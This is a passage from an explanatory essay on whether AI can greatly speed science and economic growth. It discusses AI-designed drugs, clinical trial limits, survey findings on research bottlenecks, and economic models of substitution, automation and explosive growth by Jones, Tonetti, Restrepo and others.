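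Results since then are mixed. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of rentosertib, a drug for which AI suggested both the biological target and the molecule. For 12 weeks, 71 patients with a scarring lung disease took either the drug or a placebo. On average, patients on the highest dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more air at the end than at the start, while those on the placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. Those two groups had only 18 and 17 patients, so the result is promising but far from proof. Insilico Medicine, the company behind the drug, took about 18 months to get from a target to a candidate drug. Trials had taken more than three further years by the time the results came out, and the largest trial was still to come.

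In May 2025 another AI-focused company, Recursion, dropped a drug for a disease of the brain's blood vessels after longer follow-up failed to confirm early signs of benefit. In December 2025 Takeda announced that zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill, had succeeded in two phase III trials. The pill's designers relied heavily on physical simulation as well as machine learning, so it counts as AI-designed only under a broad definition. In September 2026 Hall wrote in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that drug discovery had not sped up nearly as much as mathematics.

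Better drugs could also make the trials themselves shorter. Amodei argues in *Machines of Loving Grace* that trials are slow partly because so many drugs barely work. A standard rule of thumb supports him. To detect an effect of size $d$, measured in standard deviations, a trial needs roughly

$n = 16/d^2$

patients in each group. An effect of a quarter of a standard deviation takes 256 patients a group, but an effect twice as large takes only 64. Recruiting 128 people is much quicker than recruiting 512. Rare side effects are another matter. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing a harm that strikes one patient in 1,000, researchers have to treat about 3,000 people, however well the drug works.

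### The first Covid vaccines

The first mRNA vaccines against Covid-19 were designed almost instantly. They carry genetic instructions that cells use to make a harmless piece of the virus. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence on 11 January 2020, and Moderna and American government scientists settled on a design two days later.

| Stage of Moderna's vaccine | Dates in 2020 | Days |
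|---|---|---|
| Design | 11 to 13 January | 2 |
| Making and checking the first doses | 13 January to 16 March | 63 |
| Early trials | 16 March to 27 July | 133 |
| Main trial, up to the first results | 27 July to 16 November | 112 |
| Further results and emergency authorisation | 16 November to 18 December | 32 |

Design took two of the 342 days, so a machine that did it instantly would have saved less than 1 percent of the time. But those two days don't include the decades of work on mRNA and years of work on related coronaviruses that the design drew on. A superhuman system might have done more good by speeding up that earlier research.

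Developing the COVID-19 vaccines in 2020 took far less time than the previous record, which was about four years for the mumps vaccine in the 1960s. Most of the time was saved because governments paid companies to start manufacturing before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, and researchers prepared each trial before the previous one had finished.

Some of the remaining delay was physical. In the main trial, volunteers received two injections four weeks apart, and researchers counted infections only from two weeks after the second. So at least 42 of the 112 days had to pass before the first infection could count. The researchers then had to wait for people to fall ill. Of the first 95 cases among the 30,000 volunteers, 90 were in the placebo group. Showing that a weaker vaccine worked would have required more cases, and so probably more time.

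Deliberately infecting volunteers might have given an answer sooner, but regulators and ethicists were wary of doing this with a new disease that had no reliable treatment. Other delays were administrative. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, note that American regulators held a key meeting on the similar Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results. They suggest that a rule requiring 15 days' public notice may have been partly responsible. Reviewers also needed time to read the data, and a fast, trusted AI system could have helped with that, but officials would still have had to decide to change the notice rule.

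MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to bring a century of technological progress in under a decade, but unevenly across fields. They expect mathematics, computer science and computational biology to move fastest, while drug development and high-energy particle physics lag because their experiments are slow or expensive.

### More ideas than experiments

There are already signs of this unevenness. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 637 scientists in Britain and the United States, conducted for Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech. The scientists said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average and that they put most of that time back into research. But 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 percent said it had shrunk. About 44 percent said their main bottleneck had moved in the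 past two years towards later stages such as physical experiments and data collection.

A growing backlog isn't necessarily a bad sign. Suppose a laboratory can run ten tests a month, and AI raises its supply of ideas from ten to twenty a month. The backlog grows by ten a month, but the laboratory makes at least as many discoveries as before, and more if it picks the better ten ideas to test. The survey did not measure the quality of the ideas, though *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) reports Codreanu's view that many seem worth considering.

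Checking AI's output also uses up some of the time it saves. Codreanu told Hall that 46 percent of the scientists who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of that time checking its output. In fields such as biology, checking an answer can mean doing an experiment, which a mathematical proof doesn't require. To check a predicted protein function, for example, a biologist has to make the protein and test it in a living system.

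The scientists surveyed came from online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users, and they estimated their own time savings. Google also sells AI, so it has an incentive to overstate those savings but little reason to exaggerate the problems that AI leaves unsolved. The findings about laboratory bottlenecks are therefore easier to believe than the estimated saving of seven hours.

Choosing what to test is a mental task. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) suggests weighing how plausible an idea is, what the test would cost, and how much the result would reduce uncertainty. The last matters because a safe experiment may teach researchers little. About half of the scientists in the survey said AI encouraged safer projects in their own work, so making research easier doesn't automatically lead to better choices. Codreanu is optimistic that AI can help rank hypotheses,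 but someone still has to choose between an easy test of a small idea and an expensive test of a big one.

The gain from choosing tests better is also limited. If one test in ten succeeds today, perfect choices could multiply successes by at most ten, and if half already succeed, by at most two. Beyond that, a laboratory can get more successes only by running more tests.

### Research gains by field

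Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (November 2026) estimates how much more research each field could produce with AI. A team of economists led by Johannes Hermle, Ben Jones and Lukas Althoff analyzed about 207,000 research sessions with the company's Claude models and surveyed 528 scientists. The table shows estimated research output as a multiple of today's, with the research budget unchanged.

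| Field | Today's AI, widely adopted | AI does 75% of non-physical work | AI does all non-physical work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 1.96 | Nearly 8 | 15 to 16 |
| Statistics | 2.02 | About 7 | 15 to 16 |
| Chemistry | 1.41 | 2 to 3 | 3 to 4 |

The ceiling of about 16 comes from the relative cost of human and AI work. *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, gives the assumptions that a researcher costs $95 an hour, an AI agent costs $30 an hour, and the agent does an hour of the researcher's work in 0.2 hours. So $6 of AI replaces $95 of human work, a ratio of about 16. If AI cost half as much, the ceiling in computer science would double.

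Cheaper AI would do much less for chemistry, where hands-on work takes up roughly 40 percent of researchers' time. Suppose that every chemistry project needs the same hours at the bench as before, at the same wages. The cost of a project, as a share of today's cost, would be

$0.4 + 0.6/16 = 0.44$

so the same budget would pay for about 2.3 times as many projects. Even free AI would raise this only to 2.5. The study's own estimate of three to four is higher, presumably because its model lets scientists replace some bench work with computation. Jones has a general formula for research of this kind, in which the tasks that AI can't do come to dominate the result.

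These results come from a model, and nobody has yet observed gains on this scale. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026), a news report on the study, adds that the estimates do not fully account for equipment and materials, or for the quality of the hypotheses. Counting hours of work also leaves out time spent waiting. A culture that takes ten minutes to set up and ten days to grow adds only ten minutes to a chemist's or biologist's working hours. Researchers can work on other projects during the ten days, so a field could produce three times as many results a year even if each result took nearly as long as before.

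The chemistry estimate also assumes that people keep doing the bench work, though robots already do some of it. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that existing systems can automate only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder. Automated laboratories can also be prohibitively expensive.

### Electricity and the grid

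AI systems themselves depend on slow construction. Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (2026). In November 2026 the International Energy Agency (IEA) projected that this would reach 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030 under governments' stated policies. This amounts to growth of about 16 percent a year.

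The IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2026* (2026), as summarised in Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026), reports that data centre growth is being held back by delays in connecting to the grid and by shortages of power equipment, memory and chip packaging (the step that joins finished chips together). Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the local grids can now support, and developers will not build all of them.

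Part of this is a queueing problem. A developer who is unsure which grid will have room has a reason to apply in several places, so grid operators have to study projects that nobody will build. Grid studies are mostly calculation, so AI could do them much faster. Operators could also discourage speculative applications by asking for larger deposits, which requires no new technology.

Changing how data centres use power might help even more. A grid has to meet demand in its busiest hours, so it has spare capacity for most of the year. Norris and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Load Growth*, estimate that American grids could take on 76 gigawatts of new demand without major expansion if the new users cut their consumption by an average of 0.25 percent over the year, equivalent to switching off completely for about 22 hours. The estimate covers generating capacity but not bottlenecks on particular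 power lines, so some sites would still have to wait for new cables and transformers. Even so, much of the delay seems to come from how people run the grid.

### Factories that build factories

Today's shortages of electrical transformers and laboratories would matter less if machines could build more of both. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, an analysis on a web forum, calculates that an economy could double in about a year if robots and AI did all the work.

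The calculation estimates how quickly the existing stock of factories and machines could reproduce itself. In a simplified version with invented numbers, factories worth $100 produce $75 of new equipment a year after the cost of materials and energy, while $10 of the old equipment wears out. If the owners reinvest everything, the stock grows by 65 percent a year. The full analysis covers 398 sectors, using US government data on what each one buys from the others, and finds the mix of industries that can grow fastest together. Economists call that mix's growth rate the von Neumann growth rate.

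The table shows how the doubling time lengthens as the analysis adds more realistic assumptions, each on top of those above it.

| Assumption added | Plants staffed around the clock, with normal downtime | Plants that never stop |
|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 10 months | 6 months |
| Robots and computing cost money | 11 months | 7 months |
| Mining gets costlier and fossil fuels need replacing | 12 months | 7 months |
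| Equipment and buildings take time to deliver | 14 months | 9 months |
| People consume part of the output | 26 months | 15 months |

Even the slowest of these rates is about 38 percent a year, above the 30 percent that economists usually call explosive growth. If plants kept their present working hours, that rate would be about 26 percent.

By comparison, South Korea's stock of physical capital grew by about 13 percent a year at the peak of its economic boom, according to *Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit*, a forum post by an engineer. At that rate, a stock takes more than five years to double. China's electricity production grew by about 14 percent a year from 2004 to 2007. The engineer argues that such records are a poor guide, because much of the price of a complex machine pays for skilled labour somewhere in its supply chain. A hospital scanner can cost over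 $1 million partly because specialists make its parts in small numbers. If that labour were nearly free, the same spending would buy far more machines.

The forum analysis conservatively assumes no new technology beyond what automation requires. More generously, it assumes that robots can do every physical job and that each robot body costs about $30,000. At that price, a robot doing $30-an-hour work nearly all the time would pay for itself in six weeks. If robots and computing both cost ten times as much, the doubling time at the second step in the table rises from 11 to 18 months, which is still very fast. The conclusion therefore depends much more on whether capable robots exist than on their price.

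Machinery would also have to rise from about 1 percent of output to 17 percent, and construction from 5 to 20 percent. According to the analysis, that transition would take several years. Energy is another serious constraint, because building enough capital to make the economy four times as large would use up most of the world's recoverable oil. With solar power and batteries instead, the doubling time would be about 18 months, ignoring delays and consumption. That partly answers Fukuyama's argument that fast growth would soon run out of energy, though the main calculation doesn't include limits on land or fresh water.

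Slow construction reduces growth surprisingly little in the model. The final figures assume an average wait of six months for structures. If the wait were two years, the economy would still double in about 17 months, before counting costlier resources or consumption. But the model assumes every delay eventually ends, so it doesn't account for a town that refuses to allow a mine or a power line.

More factories would help science by supplying more laboratories. If the number of factories doubled every 26 months, there could be about 25 times as many after ten years. The added laboratories could run far more experiments at once, but cells would divide no faster. Clinical trials would also run short of volunteers. Suppose 2,000 people in a country have a rare disease and one in ten will volunteer for a trial. A trial that needs 128 patients would take most of those 200 volunteers, so researchers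 could test only one drug at a time, however many they had designed.

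## What do economic models say when one input becomes nearly unlimited?

A country with hundreds of promising drugs and only 200 willing patients has one plentiful input and one scarce one. The standard way for economists to estimate what the plentiful input is worth is to divide production into tasks, choose a number for how easily one task can replace another, and assume that some tasks can be done in unlimited amounts. Depending on those choices, the result can be a 2 percent gain or a hundredfold one, so economists who use nearly the same equations can disagree completely about AI.

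### The weak-link model

The elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma), measures how easily one task can replace another. Suppose the price of one task falls by 10 percent relative to the price of another. If buyers respond by using about 5 percent more of the first task relative to the second, σ is about 0.5. If they use about 20 percent more, σ is about 2. When σ is below one, every task is essential, and even an infinite amount of one cannot make up for the lack of another.

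Economists call such tasks weak links. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes the well-known example of the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 because rubber seals had gone brittle in the cold. The quality of everything else on board made no difference.

In the simplest version of the model, an economy has a great many equally important tasks, and output is a kind of average of them:

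$Y = \left(\int_0^1 Y_i^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma}\,di\right)^{\sigma/(\sigma-1)}$

$Y_i$ is the amount of task $i$ that people or machines complete, and the integral adds up all the tasks, numbered from 0 to 1. When σ is 0.5, the formula is the harmonic mean, in which low values count for much more than high ones.

Suppose there are $L$ workers spread evenly over the tasks, each producing one unit. Every $Y_i$ then equals $L$, and so does output. Now let a share $s$ of the tasks become unlimited. Because σ is below one, the exponent inside the integral is negative, and infinity raised to a negative power is zero. The unlimited tasks drop out of the sum, which leaves

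$Y = \left((1-s)\,L^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma}\right)^{\sigma/(\sigma-1)} = (1-s)^{-\sigma/(1-\sigma)}\,L$

This is the result if all the workers stay where they are. But those in the unlimited tasks no longer add anything there. If they spread out over the remaining tasks, each of those gets $L/(1-s)$ workers instead of $L$, and output rises by a further factor of $1/(1-s)$. The total increase is then

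$(1-s)^{-1/(1-\sigma)}$

With σ at 0.5 and 60 percent of tasks unlimited, output rises to 2.5 times its original level if workers stay in their current tasks, and to 6.25 times if they move to the remaining ones. With 90 percent of tasks unlimited, it rises to 10 times if they stay and 100 times if they move. The table shows how much these results change with σ.

| σ | 60% unlimited, workers stay | 60% unlimited, workers move | 90% unlimited, workers stay | 90% unlimited, workers move |
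|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 2.8 times | 1.3 times | 13 times |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 27 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 6.25 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.75 | 16 | 39 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

Instant design would make the ten-year water project 1.11 times as fast. The same calculation gives this figure when σ is 0.5, a tenth of the work is unlimited and nobody changes jobs.

Moving workers to the remaining tasks matters most when bottlenecks are strong. With σ at 0.1, making 90 percent of tasks unlimited raises output by less than a third if nobody moves, but thirteenfold if everyone does. Unlimited thinking would then be valuable mainly because it freed people to do other work. The real figure would probably fall between the two cases, because some workers would be poorly suited to the remaining tasks, as an accountant might be to nursing, and some of those tasks would be short of land or machines and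 could not use more people.

### Unlimited software

Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that a desktop computer today has about 100 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s, but nobody's productivity has risen nearly that much. He says that computers can invert a matrix almost instantly, but people still have to decide which one.

Software accounts for about 2 percent of GDP, and the Stanford economist Jones calculates that unlimited software would make the country only about 2 percent richer, in slides for a May talk also called *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). The formula for workers who stay put gives the same result when σ is 0.5. If tasks differ in importance, their share of spending replaces $s$ in the formula, so GDP rises by a factor of 1/0.98. The gain is 0.9 percent when σ is 0.3 and 6 percent when σ is 0.75.

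The example counts only the work that software does now. Unlimited software would presumably also take over work that people do, which would make $s$ larger. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) considers a much bigger change, in which AI does all mental work without limit. About two thirds of GDP goes to labour. If half of that pays for mental work, $s$ is one third, and with σ at 0.3 GDP rises by only about 19 percent.

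But this calculation also assumes that the displaced thinkers contribute nothing elsewhere. If they moved into the remaining jobs and did them equally well, they would double the labour available there, and the same equations would give a gain of about 48 percent. If σ were also 0.5, GDP would double. All of these gains are one-off and exclude the effects of anything the machines might invent.

Charles Jones also says in his slides that making 17 of 20 links infinitely strong can have modest effects, but whether they are modest depends on σ. If nobody changed jobs, output would rise to 2.3 times its original level with σ at 0.3, and to 6.7 times with σ at 0.5.

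His essay adds a warning that follows from the same equations. Suppose there are ten equal tasks and σ is 0.5. Making one unlimited raises output by 11 percent, but cutting one to a tenth of its level lowers output by 47 percent. So a system that was superhuman only at software could do great damage by breaking one essential service, such as the financial system, long before it could make everyone rich.

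### How strong are the bottlenecks?

Jones and Tonetti use a σ of 0.3. They cite a review of published estimates, which also gives 0.3, and two recent papers with estimates of 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. These estimates measure how easily machines replace workers in general. Some of that replacement comes from firms handing whole tasks to machines, so the estimates are upper limits on how easily one task can replace another.

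Spending on computers also suggests that computing does not easily replace other things. If it did, people would have spent a growing share of their money on it as it got cheaper. In the United States, the share of business income that goes to computers rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent during the boom of the late 1990s, but it has since fallen to 3.0 percent, even though computers are now everywhere.

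This is good evidence that σ is below one for the kind of computing people had over those decades. It is weaker evidence about superhuman intelligence, which would also be better than people at deciding which matrix to invert. In the model, that difference means a larger $s$, and σ may not change. Past computers made a narrow set of tasks almost free, and we don't know how much AI would widen that set.

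The estimates of σ also come from ordinary changes in prices and wages. Nobody has observed a third of the economy become unlimited, so using these estimates in the formulas means extrapolating far beyond the conditions in which economists measured σ.

The answer also depends on how finely work is divided into tasks. Jones and Tonetti assume that the list of tasks never changes and people only invent new ways to do them. Farmers, for example, have always tilled the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor. Treating each malaria patient is a permanent bottleneck if it is on the list, but if the task is instead defined as preventing malaria deaths, a one-off vaccine is an enormous improvement in an old task. The choice of list can therefore make what Amodei calls routing around an obstacle look impossible or easy.

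### Automation since 1950

Jones and Tonetti also looked at what automation has done so far. In their model, a firm gives a task to a machine once the machine is cheaper than a worker. At that moment the two cost the same, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes afterwards, because the machine keeps improving and the worker hardly does. This gives a simple equation for productivity growth:

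productivity growth = baseline + capital's share of income × machines' lead

The baseline covers improvements in people's skill at each task and everything else not due to better machines. The machines' lead is how much faster they improve than people do. For American private business from 1950 to 2023, the baseline was about −0.1 percent a year, capital's share averaged 35 percent, and the machines' lead was 3.6 percentage points a year. Together these give growth of about 1.2 percent a year, nearly all of it from machines.

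To calculate the lead, Jones and Tonetti needed to know how much work machines had taken over, which no statistical office records. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list at least 100 essential tasks in each industry that already existed in 1950 and that people could in principle do, and to estimate how far machines had taken over each task, decade by decade. By these estimates, machines did 33 percent of the tasks in private business in 1950, 55 percent in 1975, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023. Jones and Tonetti call this measurement heroic. They also assumed that the tasks firms automate next take at least as much labour as the average task that people still do.

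They then asked what would have happened if machines had kept improving at the same rate but had never taken on a new task after 1950. At least 87 percent of the productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. The improving machines would have made the same third of tasks very cheap, but the other two thirds would have limited output. Capital's share of income, which was 42 percent in 2023, would have fallen almost to zero.

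The 87 percent figure depends heavily on its assumptions. With σ at 0.1, it falls to 57 percent. If ChatGPT's estimate of the pace of automation is twice the true one, the calculated minimum for the machines' lead falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and the method can no longer show that automation mattered much. The calculation also assumes that inventors would have improved machines just as quickly if machines had had fewer uses.

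Still, the basic result is plausible. Growth has come mainly from giving machines new kinds of work, and making them better at what they already do brings diminishing gains. If this holds for superhuman AI, the range of tasks a system can do matters more than how far it surpasses people at any one of them.

### Two simulated futures

Jones and Tonetti also simulate the future. In their model, new ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research, which produces more ideas. In one simulation, the pattern of American business since 1950 continues. In the other, every machine in the economy improves as fast as computers have, a scenario Charles Jones calls "Moore's Law everywhere".

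The results have changed between versions. In the newest, from his slides of 1 May 2026, growth rises from 2 percent a year to 3 percent over several decades if AI continues past trends. If Moore's Law applies everywhere, growth reaches 13 percent, which happens in 2040 according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). The paper's March version put growth in 2040 at just under 10 percent. The figure for the machines' lead also changed, from at least 5 percentage points a year in a February abstract, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), to at least 3 in the March version.

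Each simulation has three variants. In one, machines eventually do everything, and growth explodes. In another, 3 percent of tasks always need people, and growth eventually falls to 0.5 percent a year, the assumed rate at which people improve at those tasks. In the middle variant, the share of work that needs people shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. If AI progress is gradual and continues past trends, the three growth paths look the same for about 75 years in the March version, so nobody could tell from growth figures this century whether some tasks will permanently limit growth.

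For the middle variant, one number decides whether growth explodes. It measures how strongly ideas lead to more ideas, and in the March version it is roughly

$\Phi \approx \dfrac{g_\ell + x/(1-\sigma)}{g_Y}$

Here $g_\ell$ is the rate at which people improve (0.5 percent a year), $x$ is the share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, and $g_Y$ is the economy's total growth, about 3 percent including population growth. When Φ is above one, growth explodes. If AI automates tasks at the past rate, $x$ is 1.7 percent and Φ is close to one (0.95 by the exact calculation). In the computer simulation, $x$ is 4 percent and Φ is about 2.

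The first simulation is therefore very near the threshold. Even with Φ at 0.95, growth would eventually settle at 19 percent a year, though only after a very long time. If σ were 0.5 instead of 0.3, with the other numbers unchanged, the rough formula would give a Φ of 1.3. The slow growth in this simulation depends on a low σ and on automation continuing at its historical pace. Both assumptions are open to doubt, and a superhuman system would be a reason to expect faster automation.

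### Smarter machines in the laboratory

Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) comes closest to quantifying Amodei's "marginal returns to intelligence". Jones also helped lead the Anthropic study that estimated research gains by field. In his model, a laboratory divides a fixed budget between people and machines, and the gain from AI depends on the share of research tasks that machines do, how well they do them, and how strong the bottlenecks are.

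For a small improvement, the result is simple:

percentage rise in the rate of progress = machines' share of research spending × percentage rise in machines' skill

About a third of research spending goes on things other than labour. If all of that went on machines, making them 10 percent better would speed up progress by about 3.3 percent. This overestimates the effect, because much of the money pays for buildings and materials that AI can't replace.

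Larger improvements bring diminishing returns. With bottlenecks equivalent to a σ of 0.5, making all existing machines infinitely good would multiply the rate of progress by $(1 - 1/3)^{-2}$, or 2.25. This is the formula for workers who move, because the laboratory can shift its budget to the remaining tasks. If AI can improve only half of the non-labour tasks, progress would be at most 1.44 times as fast.

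The gains become much larger when AI also takes over human researchers' work. The table uses the same bottleneck strength and assumes that machines start with a third of the spending and half of the tasks.

| Share of human research tasks that AI takes over | Speed-up with unlimited skill | Rise in machines' skill needed for a tenfold speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times | Impossible |
| 25% | 4 | Impossible |
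| 50% | 9 | Impossible |
| 60% | 14 | About 100 times |
| 80% | 56 | About 10 times |
| 90% | 225 | About 6 times |

So even Amodei's country of geniuses would fall short of a tenfold speed-up unless computers could do at least about half of what researchers now do. Past that point, the brilliance required of the machines falls quickly as they take over more tasks. The table is also optimistic, because its figures assume that microscopes, particle accelerators and buildings improve as much as computing does.

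The formula can be checked against the estimates by field. Hands-on work takes about 40 percent of chemists' time, and Anthropic's study implies that AI would do the rest at about a sixteenth of the cost. With σ at 0.5, the same budget would then produce

$(0.4 + 0.6/\sqrt{16})^{-2} = 3.3$

times as much research, within the study's range of three to four. The earlier figure of 2.3 assumed that every project needs a fixed amount of bench work, which means a σ of zero.

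Benjamin Jones has some direct evidence for strong bottlenecks in research. In 2019 he and Mohammad Ahmadpoor estimated how contributions combine in hundreds of scientific and technical fields, and the median field had a σ of about 0.5. However, they studied how much the members of a team depend on one another, and machines might combine with people differently. Jones also mentions his own field, economics, which has advanced far less than the speed of its calculations. A computer takes a minute to invert a matrix that would take him a lifetime by hand.

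Faster research would then meet a second set of bottlenecks in the wider economy. If batteries improve tenfold and house-building barely changes, average productivity will grow at a rate closer to that of house-building. Progress may also slow after the first surge, because ideas tend to get harder to find. But growth could speed up by far less than tenfold and still make people much richer. Jones calculates that raising productivity growth from 1.8 to 2.6 percent a year would make living standards about 50 times today's in 150 years, compared with about 15 times at the current rate.

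### Thinking and doing

Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, divide the economy into an intelligence sector, whose work needs no body, and a physical sector, which includes surgery and classroom teaching as well as manual labour. They place the bottleneck in the physical sector. Arms, shovels and trucks do the physical work, and intelligence helps people use them well. Once people are using a truck as well as possible, more intelligence adds nothing, which they call saturation.

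Their equation for output is

$Y = \left(\tau P^{\rho} + (1-\tau)\,I^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$

where $P$ is physical work, $I$ is intelligence, τ sets the importance of physical work, and ρ equals $(\sigma-1)/\sigma$. As an example, let both sectors matter equally and start at 1, and keep physical work fixed.

| Amount of intelligence | Output when σ = 0.5 | Output when σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
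| 10 | 1.82 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 30 |
| Unlimited | 2 | Unlimited |

With σ at 0.5, the first tenfold increase in intelligence adds 82 percent to output and the second adds only 9 percent. With σ at 2, intelligence can substitute for physical work, and output can grow without limit. Kording and Marinescu think this difference explains much of the argument between AI researchers, many of whom implicitly treat thinking as a substitute for physical work, and economists, many of whom treat the two as complements.

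Their case for complements is partly that intelligence is growing much faster than the capacity for physical work. They report that the price of AI for a given task halves about every six months. The price of an industrial robot took 30 years to fall from over $100,000 to about $20,000, and American businesses' capital input has grown by only 3.4 percent a year since 1987.

Kording and Marinescu also give weaker evidence that intelligence is already saturating. The psychologist Lewis Terman followed children with IQs above 140, most of whom did reasonably well but not spectacularly, and he had rejected two future Nobel Prize winners because of their test scores. This shows that IQ is an imperfect guide to achievement, but it is little evidence about a mind far outside the human range. Kording and Marinescu also cite findings that the number of researchers keeps rising while the productivity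 of research falls by 8 to 10 percent a year. That could mean that more intelligence is nearly worthless, or that the remaining problems are hard enough to need far more of it.

In the model's main simulation, which holds the stock of AI fixed, wages first rise as AI takes over mental tasks, then fall as people crowd into physical work. If the stock of AI doubles every six months, wages rise and then level off, without falling. After that, workers can gain only from more physical equipment. These results assume that machines can't do most physical work, and robots that built more robots would remove the ceiling.

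### If machines can do all essential work

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, starts from the opposite assumption. In his model, AGI means that computing power can do every kind of valuable work, including physical work through machines, at some finite cost. This is a broader ability than outperforming people at mental tasks. He also assumes that computing power grows without limit.

Restrepo divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as growing food and producing energy, has to expand for the economy to keep growing. Otherwise, its price will rise without limit. Supplementary work, perhaps including crafts and live performance, can stay the same size without limiting growth.

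He proves that machines eventually take on all bottleneck work. Suppose they did everything except nursing, and nursing were a bottleneck. As computing grew, other output would keep rising while the amount of nursing stayed fixed, so an extra hour of nursing would become more and more valuable. Eventually it would be worth more than the computing needed to replace a nurse, however much that took, and someone would pay to automate the work. The scarcity that slows growth in the weak-link models therefore gives people a reason to automate in this one.

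After that, computing power and human labour simply add together. If every kind of work is a bottleneck, output is

$Y = A\,(Q + H)$

where $Q$ is the economy's computing power, $H$ is the amount of computing needed to replace all human workers, and $A$ is how much output a unit of computing produces. Suppose $H$ and $Q$ both start at 100. If computing power grows tenfold, the total rises from 200 to 1,100, and after another tenfold increase it reaches 10,100. In the long run, output grows as fast as computing does. Wages don't fall to zero, because people still save some computing, but their share of income does.

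Applying AGI to science makes growth faster still. Restrepo's growth rate becomes

$g_Y = g_Q\,(1 + 1/\beta)$

where $g_Q$ is the growth rate of computing power and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 2 and computing grows by 10 percent a year, output grows by 15 percent. There is no explosion, because Restrepo takes the growth of computing as given. When machines do everything in the model by Jones and Tonetti, the economy reinvests its growing output in more machines and research, and growth does explode.

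These two papers contradict each other less than they seem to. Restrepo describes the end of a process that Jones and Tonetti also allow for in one of their variants. His results follow almost entirely from the assumption that machines can eventually do every essential task, and they don't predict how many years that will take. He defends this assumption even for therapy and medical care, arguing that few people would insist on a human therapist if they could have an AI version of the world's best ones at any hour.

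Natural resources are a harder problem for Restrepo's argument. If land or some mineral is essential and its supply is fixed, it becomes the new bottleneck, and output can't keep growing in line with computing. Restrepo expects AGI to help expand such supplies, which is reasonable, but his proof doesn't establish it. He discloses that he sits on an economic advisory council for Anthropic.

### Aiming at the bottlenecks

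Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, considers Jones and Tonetti's work a fair account of the past but doubts that it will change any optimist's mind. He was responding to an earlier version, in which output was 4 percent higher by 2040 and an explosion might become visible after 2100. His objections also apply to the newer versions because the basic equations are the same.

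One objection is that inventors choose which problems to work on. In the model, research adds to a single stock of ideas, which improves machines in a fixed pattern across all tasks. Real inventors work on whatever earns the most, which is fixing bottlenecks. Charles Jones similarly notes in his slides that weak links earn high returns because they are scarce. But inventors had the same incentive after 1950, so the historical pace of automation already includes their efforts. The objection is stronger if AI makes research easier to redirect. A company can't retrain thousands of chemists to work on home care, but it could assign thousands of copies of an AI system to the problem the same day.

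Coey also points out that the model has no separate place for AI that improves AI. It puts ideas for better chips and better shampoo into the same stock, and the feedback runs slowly through the output of the whole economy. He suggests adding digital workers as a third input alongside people and machines. Investment could increase their number quickly, whereas human labour grows slowly. This would help with any task that a digital worker can do, but not with tasks that need hands.

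Jones and Tonetti assume that each task goes entirely to people or entirely to machines, so in their model better machines never make a worker more skilled at a bottleneck task. But if AI helped each nurse look after twice as many patients, nursing would become less of a bottleneck without anyone automating it.

Coey admits that suggesting extensions is much easier than building them. Other economists have built similar models, some of which allow explosive growth despite strong bottlenecks. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), data makes machines better at the tasks they already do, helps them take on new ones and never wears out, which is enough for growth to explode in a finite time. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can explode if automation spreads quickly enough. So bottlenecks alone don't rule out explosive growth, and the models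 that predict slow growth also depend on automation being slow.

His most general objection is that numbers from the past may not apply. Jones and Tonetti use data from decades when people did most of the thinking to estimate how research money turns into ideas. AI might change that relationship by helping scientists combine earlier work or choose better experiments. This criticism is fair, but it applies to any forecast based on history, and it leaves the size of the change unknown.

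The pace of automation is the most useful number to watch, though the main estimate of it so far comes from asking ChatGPT. At 1.7 percent a year, the share of work that still needs people halves in about 41 years. At 4 percent it halves in about 17 years, and at 10 percent in about seven. A measured rise in the pace would be evidence against the slow simulation well before it showed up in growth figures.

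## How long did earlier general-purpose technologies take to pay off?

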